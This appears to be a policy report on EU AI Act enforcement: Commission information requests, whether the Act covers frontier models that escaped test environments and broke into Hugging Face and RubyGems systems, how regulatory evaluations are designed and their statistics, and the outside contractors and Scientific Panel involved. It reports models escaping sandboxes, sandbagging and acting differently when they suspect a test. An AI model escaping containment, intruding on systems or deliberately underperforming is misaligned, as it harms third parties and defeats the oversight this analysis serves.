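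The reader can also compare the result with competitors' reports. Two models might do equally well on public programming tests while one company reports a hacking success rate for its model that is half the other's. The gap could come from a real difference in training, or one team may not have tried as hard.

Last, an official should check the company's statement of what would invalidate its reasoning. "A major increase in capability" is of little use, but "success by any outside team at one of these 30 tasks" is much better because the Office can find out whether it has happened.

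### How a file becomes a case

Suppose a firm that builds products on this model tells the Office that one of its customers used the model to break into a network. Judging by the job descriptions in the Commission's 2026 call, the work would divide roughly as follows.

The operations specialist logs the tip and finds that the model's provider has sent no incident report. The technologist judges whether the tip is plausible, given the earlier test results. The lawyer works out which duty might be at stake. If the model could always do this, the provider may have evaluated it badly. If the customer got around the safeguards, the mitigations may be weak. If the provider knew about the break-in and did not report it, it may have broken the reporting duty.

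The three would then draft a request for information. The technologist would ask for the number of attempts at each task, the full logs of the failures and the date of the version tested, because a lawyer working alone might only ask the company to describe its testing and get 40 pages without those details. The lawyer would check that the Commission needs each answer to assess compliance, since the company could object to questions that go further. The operations specialist would track the deadline and chase a late reply. The technologist would compare the reply with what the company wrote before, because the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers.

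If the suspicion remains, the Commission can open formal proceedings. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) covers how proceedings open and close, the company's written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings, the company's access to the file, and the time limits for imposing a fine. McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, that the Commission may also interview the company's staff. Having a technologist in these interviews helps, at least for noticing when an engineer is being evasive or a question makes no sense.

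The technologist must be able to reproduce each figure in the preliminary findings from material in the file. Paralegals prepare that material for the company to read, but they need technical advice on what to black out. A competitor's test results are a trade secret, and a transcript that shows exactly how the model got into the network could be dangerous to copy.

To justify a fine, the lawyer has to establish how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is partly a technical question, because it depends on whether a competent team would have seen the problem in its logs.

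### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler, the Commission sent its first formal requests under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Some providers of the most advanced models also received questions about their duties under Article 55, on three topics:

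- security, including how they stop people or AI from stealing a model;
- external evaluation, including how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- monitoring, meaning how they keep track of the ways people use a model after its release.

According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The answers on external evaluation could help officials check companies' claims that they are exempt under the code because they found no qualified evaluator.

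Not every leading provider got the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some providers in previous months, so a company missing from the list may have answered earlier.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", where "simple" probably refers to the procedure. In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring it, and needs a formal decision to compel a reply. Euractiv describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the company doesn't answer the first, and can then fine it for not responding.

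At first the Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen later said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

By then both American companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about it. According to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin, the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, Uuk summarised a report by the news outlet Rapporteur on what the Commission had asked. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new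 frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which only someone who follows the research would think to ask. These questions may come from the October requests or a further round.

Press accounts describe the Commission's actions differently. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to open that month or in January. In early December 2026, the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a case or a fine.

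Some campaigners want it to move faster. Uuk, whose institute is one of them, called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. In an open letter to EU leaders, three other organisations and a group of researchers asked for the full range of measures, up to removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. The argument for verification is stronger than the one for speed. Four months is not long for a case of this kind, but the Commission learns from a request only what a company knows and chooses to write down, and it can punish a false answer only if somebody discovers it is false.

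### Does the Act reach a test that escapes?

The incident behind many of these questions happened before the Commission had its powers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had already announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but did not know which model powered it. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July, and Google disclosed a similar one in September.

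On the narrow reading, the Act doesn't cover such a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. The legal definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that are still in research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an agent that escapes a closed test by accident.

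The Commission takes the wide reading. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The text gives this some support, because several provisions would have little purpose if every duty began at launch. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and a recital calls for providers to report serious incidents that development causes. A provider may also have to notify the Commission of a model before finishing its training.

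Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that a recital cannot override an article, and that Article 55 could mean risks that arise in development and reach the public with the finished product. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

A third argument avoids this dispute. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so its provider had to secure it and report serious incidents. The German broadcaster DW dated the launch of GPT-5.6 to the same month as the break-in. The argument therefore depends on facts a technologist would have to establish, such as whether the model was on the EU market by the day of the attack, whether OpenAI was testing the version it had released, and which model carried out which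 steps. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, so OpenAI could not easily claim that a modified test version of GPT-5.6 was a separate, unreleased one. This looks like the Commission's safest argument for the Hugging Face case. It would not cover an entirely new model that escapes before its launch, and companies have the most to learn from testing those models.

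Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI's lawyers would probably argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August. The Commission could respond by focusing on what OpenAI did afterwards, such as whether it revised its risk assessment.

The Office has acted on the wide reading but has not yet had to defend it in court. On 31 July senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, which suggests that the company did not rely on the exemption at that point. In September a Commission spokesperson said providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. According to the European Commission, the Scientific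 Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents of loss of control. The legal issue stays open when a company answers questions. But Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and such a case would force a decision on that issue.

In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed no report. Soares describes such a report as a requirement of the Act, but on the narrow reading, OpenAI may not have had to file one.

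Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest measures are poorly suited to these incidents. A recall has no effect on a model that customers can't yet use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problem. A technologist would have to write such a limit, specifying which connections a test needs, how to block the rest, and how the company should prove the block works.

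### ChatGPT under two laws

ChatGPT is difficult to supervise because more than one law clearly applies to it. The Commission has also designated it under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A separate team in the same Commission department as the AI Office enforces those duties. Which team handles a problem depends on the layer of the product involved.

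| Concern | What the law regulates | Team |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help somebody attack a network | The model, under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk | AI Office |
| The chatbot doesn't tell users that they are talking to an AI | The AI system, under the AI Act's transparency rules | AI Office |
| The service spreads illegal content or harms children | The online service, under the Digital Services Act | Digital Services Act team |

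The AI Office supervises ChatGPT as a system because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. Designation under the Digital Services Act also makes the AI Office the supervisor.

Some harms involve every layer. Suppose ChatGPT keeps encouraging a teenager's eating disorder. The Digital Services Act team would ask whether OpenAI had assessed the service's risks to children and to mental health, and whether features such as age checks worked. The AI Office would ask whether the model tends to go along with whatever a user wants, whether OpenAI had tested for this, and whether it should have reported the case as serious harm to health. Both teams would want the same conversation logs.

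The AI Act's preamble limits the duplication. If a model is part of a designated service, the Digital Services Act's risk management system counts as fulfilling the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the system doesn't cover. Help with biological weapons is probably one such risk, since the Digital Services Act deals with the effects of online services on their users and on public life. Harmful manipulation is harder to place because both laws deal with it.

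The choice of rules affects both the maximum fine and the procedure. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act and 3% under the AI Act's rules on models, and EU law restricts punishing a company twice for the same conduct. The implementing regulation from August covers cases about models, while the one for AI systems was still a draft in November.

A technologist may not know at first which team will use a finding, so it helps to establish early whether the fault lies in the model or in the product around it. One way is to send the same prompts directly to the model, without ChatGPT's instructions and filters, and see whether it still gives harmful answers.

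## Testing a model under legal powers

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a model that is on sale, but the AI Office needs a legal power to test what customers can't reach, such as the model's weights or a version without safety training. A regulatory evaluation is a structured test that a public authority runs, or appoints someone to run, under such a power. Its result may have to support an order or a fine. According to the AI Act's preamble, the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*).

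Others may run the same tasks as a regulator, but for different reasons. A provider tests its own model to decide whether to release it, and chooses its own pass mark. A safety institute tests with the company's consent, so the company can withhold whatever it doesn't want to show. A public benchmark ranks many models on one fixed set of questions, which isn't enough to establish whether a particular company broke a particular duty. A regulator must be able to prove which version it tested and why it chose its pass mark, and the company's own experts should get roughly the same result if they repeat the test.

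### From suspicion to access

Article 92 of the Act creates the power to evaluate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, fills in the detail. Together they produce this sequence:

1. The AI Office needs one of its two grounds: too little information from Article 91 requests to check compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate, perhaps after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk.
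2. The Office consults the AI Board, which has no veto.
3. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the company's own tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision gives the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing, and specifies the technical means of access.
5. The provider gives access by the deadline, without technical or other constraints that would materially impede the test.

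CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argues in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the Commission should ask for access to a model only as a last resort. The European Commission's text of Article 92 supports this for compliance checks but sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk.

The Commission may also demand a minimum speed and capacity, which can determine whether a test is possible. Giving a model ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, with 5 million tokens per attempt, would take 2.5 billion tokens. The test would finish in under two days through an interface that handles a million tokens a minute, but would take five weeks if the provider limited the interface to 50,000 a minute.

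### What access can include

The regulation lists six kinds of access, and the Commission may ask for others. It doesn't explain what each is for, but a tester would typically use them as follows:

| Access | What it lets a tester do |
|---|---|
| API | Send prompts, connect tools and count successes |
| Internal access | Try versions and tools that only the company's staff normally use |
| Source code | Check how filters and other software around the model work |
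| Weights | Retrain the model so that it stops refusing, and study its internal activity |
| Hosting infrastructure | Confirm which version is running and how well the company protects it |
| System state | Pause the model during a task, change what it is working with and let it continue |

The access "may include but is not limited to" everything that the provider's own employees have. CCIA Europe called employee-level access a dangerous precedent and wanted APIs to be the preferred method, arguing that deeper access exposes trade secrets. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) supported the wide list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, because testers can miss some dangers if they only see a model's answers.

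The level of access officials need depends on what they want to prove. If a model tested through an ordinary API breaks into a network, they have shown that it can and don't need the weights. If it fails, they may need much deeper access to find out whether it lacked the skill or held back. The regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a decision that demanded full access at once without a stated reason would be easy to challenge.

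Moving a model's weights is also dangerous, since a thief who copies them has the model. One solution is for officials to work inside the company's environment. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term probably refers to a similar arrangement. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, as Martino Lena (2026) mentions in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*.

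### Who runs the test

The Office can use its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission normally finds these experts through a public call for expressions of interest, which may produce a standing list. It can then pick people from the list without another selection round. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

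CCIA Europe objected to the direct route, arguing that the Act doesn't task the panel with evaluating models. That argument is weak because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. Its concern about impartiality is stronger. If a panel member helps write the alert about a model and then tests that model, the company's lawyers will say the tester had already made up their mind.

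A provider can submit reasoned observations about an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the person fails the Act's criteria. The clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, an error that probably won't matter but is likely to be raised in court.

### What the provider can do

A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. It can also challenge the access decision in court, but this doesn't automatically suspend the decision. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained in March that companies had no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The final regulation didn't add a way to do this.

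The provider gets fuller rights if the Commission moves towards a fine. It receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. It can normally also name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the whole file without redactions, but they can't tell the provider what they read.

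The company has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and a raw transcript that an official recorded during a test might count as one. Officials would do better to cite the important transcripts in the findings, because the Commission must then disclose them.

These rules cover only fines. The regulation has no comparable procedure for an order to mitigate a risk or withdraw a model, even though losing the European market could cost a company far more than 3% of its turnover. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Commission would still have to hear the company, but it would set the timetable.

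### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* and PPC Land describe the draft in enough detail to compare it with the text the Commission adopted on 20 July.

| Subject | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
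| Logs of the testers' activity | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Scope of access | Up to everything employees have | Must suit the evaluation's objectives, but can go beyond what employees have |
| Objection to an expert | No procedure | Reasoned observations from the provider |
| Expert's interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
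| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the listed reasons are only examples |
| Live data through an API | Commission decides the method | Commission still decides, but may invite proposals from the provider |

The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted that the proposal combined broad access powers with tightly structured rights of defence, and the final text keeps that combination. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to reply, two more than in the draft, and up to two months in complex cases. The final text added one week in ordinary cases. It kept the 50-page limit without the waiver the association had requested.

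The regulation includes the declarations of interest that Uuk asked for. He also recommended that the Commission publish at least a summary of its evaluations, but the regulation doesn't require this, and it doesn't link the length of a test to the model's complexity. He wanted the text to explicitly grant access to models with and without their safeguards. The final version doesn't mention this, though officials could probably request both versions of a model as "elements" necessary for the evaluation.

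The argument about logs is the hardest to settle. Uuk wanted providers to switch logs off because a company that watches the testers could adapt its model's behaviour. CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and suggested controlled test environments instead. The final text lets the Commission switch logs off only as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require. If the Commission does so, the company has no record of its own to compare with the findings, so the testers' log needs to be complete.

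The two sides also disagreed about interim measures. The Commission may urgently block a model from the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. CCIA Europe argued that the Act grants this power only over AI systems and that an implementing regulation can't extend it to models. The Commission kept the power. It could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, but the objection is serious enough that the first company to face such a measure will surely raise it.

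### Designing the test

Suppose the Office suspects that a model could help criminals break into hospital networks. The testers would first write a risk scenario covering who the attackers are, what they can spend and how the harm could become large enough to count as systemic. If the attackers are a gang of three moderately skilled people with €10,000, for example, those details set the testers' spending limit and how much human help the model may have.

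They then turn the scenario into tasks, say 50 simulated networks that resemble those of real hospitals. Each network needs a success condition that a computer can check, such as reading a particular file on the main server. Human experts should attempt every network beforehand, because a configuration error can make a network impossible to enter, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Contractors may supply the software, but the Office's technologists have to understand how it checks whether a task is complete.

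Next, to elicit the model's capabilities, the testers should use a version that doesn't refuse, if they can get one, and then repeat the test with the safeguards on. If the model succeeds at 60% of the tasks without safeguards and 2% with them, the safeguards work, but the model would be very useful to anyone who stole it or got around the safeguards. Officials need both figures, because either one alone would give them the wrong idea.

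The testers also need a comparison group, since criminals broke into hospitals before these models existed. They might ask 40 amateurs to attack a network with the model's help and another 40 to do it with only a search engine. If six people succeed with the search engine and 12 with the model, the success rate doubles from 15% to 30%. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model may not have helped at all. A larger trial would narrow that interval, but trials with people are expensive.

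### How sure 60% is

Say the model without safeguards gets into 30 of the 50 networks. The usual approximation for a 95% interval around a success rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.6, and n is the number of tasks, 50. The square root is 0.069, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.136, so the interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. If the trigger is set at 50%, the model hasn't clearly passed it, because a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would succeed on 30 or more tasks about one time in ten.

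If the model succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks, the interval would run from 50.4% to 69.6%, so its lower end would be just above the trigger. The Office would have to build twice as many networks to be confident, from the same score, that the model's true success rate was above the trigger.

Even this interval is optimistic, as a company's statistician would quickly notice, because the formula treats every task as independent. The testers may have saved time by designing ten networks and making five variants of each. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 tasks carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 36% and 84%.

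### What else can spoil the result

One problem is that a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, during a test. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as Uuk reports. METR also lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. He also cites a January 2026 paper in which Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators typically work through an API and can't examine a model's weights or internal activity.

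Deeper access helps testers investigate sandbagging because they can retrain a model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. But a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning, so the absence of such a statement doesn't prove that the model was trying.

Leaked tasks, by contrast, make a model look better than it is. If ten of the 50 hospital networks came from a public training site, the model may have learned the solutions. If it solved all ten, it solved only 20 of the other 40, which puts it exactly on the 50% trigger.

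A regulator has more trouble than most testers keeping its test tasks secret. Running them on a provider's computers can reveal them to the provider, which is another reason to disable logging. If the case goes ahead, the company's outside experts may also read the tasks in the case file. Those experts have to keep the tasks confidential, but the Office would be wise to build new ones for the next case.

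The score also depends on how much effort the testers make. The model might enter 18 of the networks (36%) on its first attempt and 33 (66%) if it gets ten attempts at each. Both scores are correct, but they fall on opposite sides of the trigger. According to Uuk, outside evaluators broadly agree that the thoroughness of a test depends closely on how long they have access to the model. If the Commission's decision allowed only a week, the model could therefore score low because the test was too short.

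Martino Lena argues that safety claims always involve choices, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. The AI Office has to make the same choices in its own tests, and it should write them down before the first task, including the number of attempts, the trigger and the point at which testing ends. If the trigger is 50% and testers check the score after every ten tasks, stopping as soon as it passes, the score will pass by luck more often than their statistics suggest.

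### Can the evidence support an order or a fine?

Current methods are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Refusals, sandbagging and too few attempts all make a model look weaker than it is. If the testers have excluded leaks and scoring errors, a high score probably understates what the model can do, and the company can't challenge it by arguing that they didn't push the model hard enough. A low score is much weaker evidence. Since the Commission has to prove danger to act against a company, this imbalance helps it in court, but not in deciding which models to leave alone.

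An interval of 46% to 74% could amount to the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 requires for a mitigation order, even though it doesn't clearly pass a trigger of 50%. Even at 46%, the model could break into nearly half of the networks, which would still worry any hospital. The Commission should therefore not rest its whole case on a trigger. One complete transcript of the model breaking into a realistic network without hidden human help might persuade a judge more than the percentage would.

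The bigger weakness is in inferring real-world risk from the test result. Simulated networks may have no staff who notice an intruder, and real criminals may fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The Commission would need evidence on those points too, from real attacks if possible. EU courts usually allow the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they check whether its facts are accurate and support its conclusion.

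Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation for the most drastic measures, which are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It requires only that they be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still struggle to justify a recall without a test, because the company would ask why a milder measure wasn't enough.

The European Commission's text of Article 101 allows a fine for refusing access, and officials can prove a refusal without scientific evidence. To fine a company for poor safety testing, the Commission would have to show that the company intentionally or negligently fell short of Article 55, but not that the model was dangerous.

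An evaluation could be strong evidence here. Suppose the provider reported five successes on 50 tasks, and the Office gets 30 on the same tasks with the same version. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34 to 66, so chance can't explain it. The provider would reply that better tools had come out since its own test. The Office should then repeat its test with the tools available at that time. If the gap remains, the provider would need to explain it some other way.

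Evidence about what a model tends to do is weaker than evidence about what it can do. A model that behaves well in 1,000 trials may behave differently when it classifies the situation as real, and one that misbehaves in an artificial trial may never encounter a similar situation in use. For loss of control, the record of an incident is likely to be better evidence than any test the Office could build today.

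The Commission could probably defend a mitigation order based on a well-documented dangerous ability, and a fine for testing that fell far below what others could do at the time. It would find it much harder to defend withdrawing a model because of a narrow result on one set of tasks or the model's behavior in artificial scenarios.

### No compulsory evaluation in public so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. It doesn't have to make evaluations public, so one could already have started. But with OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission was still at the stage of requesting information.

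The publicly known cases of access appear to rest on agreement with the companies. In May, the Commission welcomed OpenAI's intention to provide GPT-5.5 but didn't yet know which part of the EU administration would get it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic had not yet agreed to share its Mythos model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

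ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agency doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* gives the Act too much credit when it presents this testing as a concrete answer to people who call the Act mere paperwork. According to TNW, neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing, so outsiders can't tell whether a result describes the model's full abilities or a restricted version. A Commission spokesperson said that ENISA doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

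The EU is still building the means to run such tests. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are preparing a plan for structured access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, developed with the Joint Research Centre and due by the end of 2026. Few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so even with broad access to a model, the Commission might still have to find people to test it.

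TNW also said it was unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. ENISA's result could give the AI Office a reason to investigate systemic risk. But the Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92, so the Office would probably have to test the model again.

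## Contractors, advisers and the question of independence

The AI Office can get outside help with building and running tests. It can buy work from contractors, who must deliver what the contract specifies, and the Commission can reject that work if it is poor. The Office can also take advice from experts whom the Commission has appointed to give their own opinions, even on matters nobody asked them about. The Commission can't reject those opinions merely because they are inconvenient. Other EU bodies, such as ENISA, already employ scientists and can help too, but they won't drop their other duties whenever the Office needs them.

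### The tender for AI safety

The Commission's best-documented purchase is a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave its value as €9.08 million shortly before it opened. The Commission published the formal call on 10 July 2025, the same day as the code of practice, with bids due by 25 August. A Romanian procurement site lists an estimate of €9.33 million (licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)).

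The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five deal with one type of risk each, and their contractors have similar tasks:

- hold workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds;
- build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission;
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework;
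- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments;
- carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and uplift studies (measuring how much a model helps people do harm);
- brief officials regularly on new models, incidents, testing techniques and safeguards.

The sixth lot buys software, cloud support and a method for testing how models act as agents.

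In the biological part of the work, for example, a workshop might produce a scenario in which a biology graduate tries to grow a dangerous virus. The threshold might be the point at which a model solves laboratory problems as well as a practising virologist. The contractor would then need a test made up of such problems, and virologists' results to compare with the model's.

The thresholds may be the most useful product, because the code of practice lets providers set their own risk tiers. A contractor's threshold has no legal force, but the Commission could use it in guidance or when questioning a company that has set its tier much higher.

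FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor in the lot on harmful manipulation.

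The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech, until the end of 2028. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They will design risk models, evaluations and a technical compliance toolkit.

The winner of the cyber lot is less certain. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November that the consultancy Capgemini would lead a consortium on a very similar subject. But this was nine months after FAR.AI's announcement, so it may be a separate contract. Woollacott also suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before highly capable models reach the EU market. Contractors could design such an audit, but making it mandatory would probably require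 new legislation, because the AI Act lets companies release models without prior approval.

The budgets below come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a 2025 forum post by a procurement adviser who wanted AI safety organisations to bid.

| Lot | Budget | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Possibly Capgemini |
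| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not widely reported |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader not widely reported; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not widely reported |

The adviser complained that the same general consultancies usually win AI tenders because they know the paperwork, even if they know little about the subject. His company sells help with bids, so he had a commercial reason to say this. At least one lot, the one covering CBRN, went to specialists.

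None of these budgets pays for much of a specialist's time. If the CBRN consortium receives the full €1.8 million, its six organisations will share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each. That might pay for one experienced researcher per organisation, not counting the cost of recruiting participants for an uplift study.

### The Scientific Panel

A contractor mostly works on tasks the Commission has set, whereas the Scientific Panel can raise a problem that the Commission has overlooked or would prefer not to address.

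The Commission opened applications for the scientific panel in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed them that September. It appointed the 60 members to renewable two-year terms on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have at least one expert from each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and no more than three from any one country. At least 80% of members must come from Europe, which leaves at most 12 seats for researchers from elsewhere, including the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

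The panel's main power is to send the Commission a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts, the reasons for concern and the provider's contact details. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk, but the alert doesn't oblige it to.

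Members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. This takes the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, who must show that they need the material and that the request is proportionate. The lower requirement is sensible because a minority with a suspicion may need the documents to persuade the other members. But the AI Office can refuse the request, which may leave the minority without the evidence it needs to win a majority.

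A strong distilled model below the compute threshold would be a good candidate for an alert. Panel members who study benchmarks might notice it before the AI Office does, and they could send the alert based on public results alone.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long studied AI risk at the University of Cambridge, chairs the panel. Its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society. The panel's first known work was on the models that escaped from tests, which it discussed at a special meeting in October 2026. Uuk reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës took part in a meeting of the Advisory Forum the following month. No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December.

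The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel, but the forum's members come from industry and civil society as well as universities, partly to represent those interests. In November they elected one co-chair for commercial views, from the Portuguese company Starkdata, and one for non-commercial views, from the campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. An employee of a model provider can speak for industry in the forum but can't sit on the panel.

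### Other EU bodies

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), which helped prepare the guidelines for model providers, still does research with the AI Office. In February 2026 the two published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without overburdening companies (Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026)). Deciding how much testing is enough is a practical problem for anyone who buys tests, since a contractor can always propose another one. It may also matter in court, where a provider can argue that the Commission demanded more than it needed.

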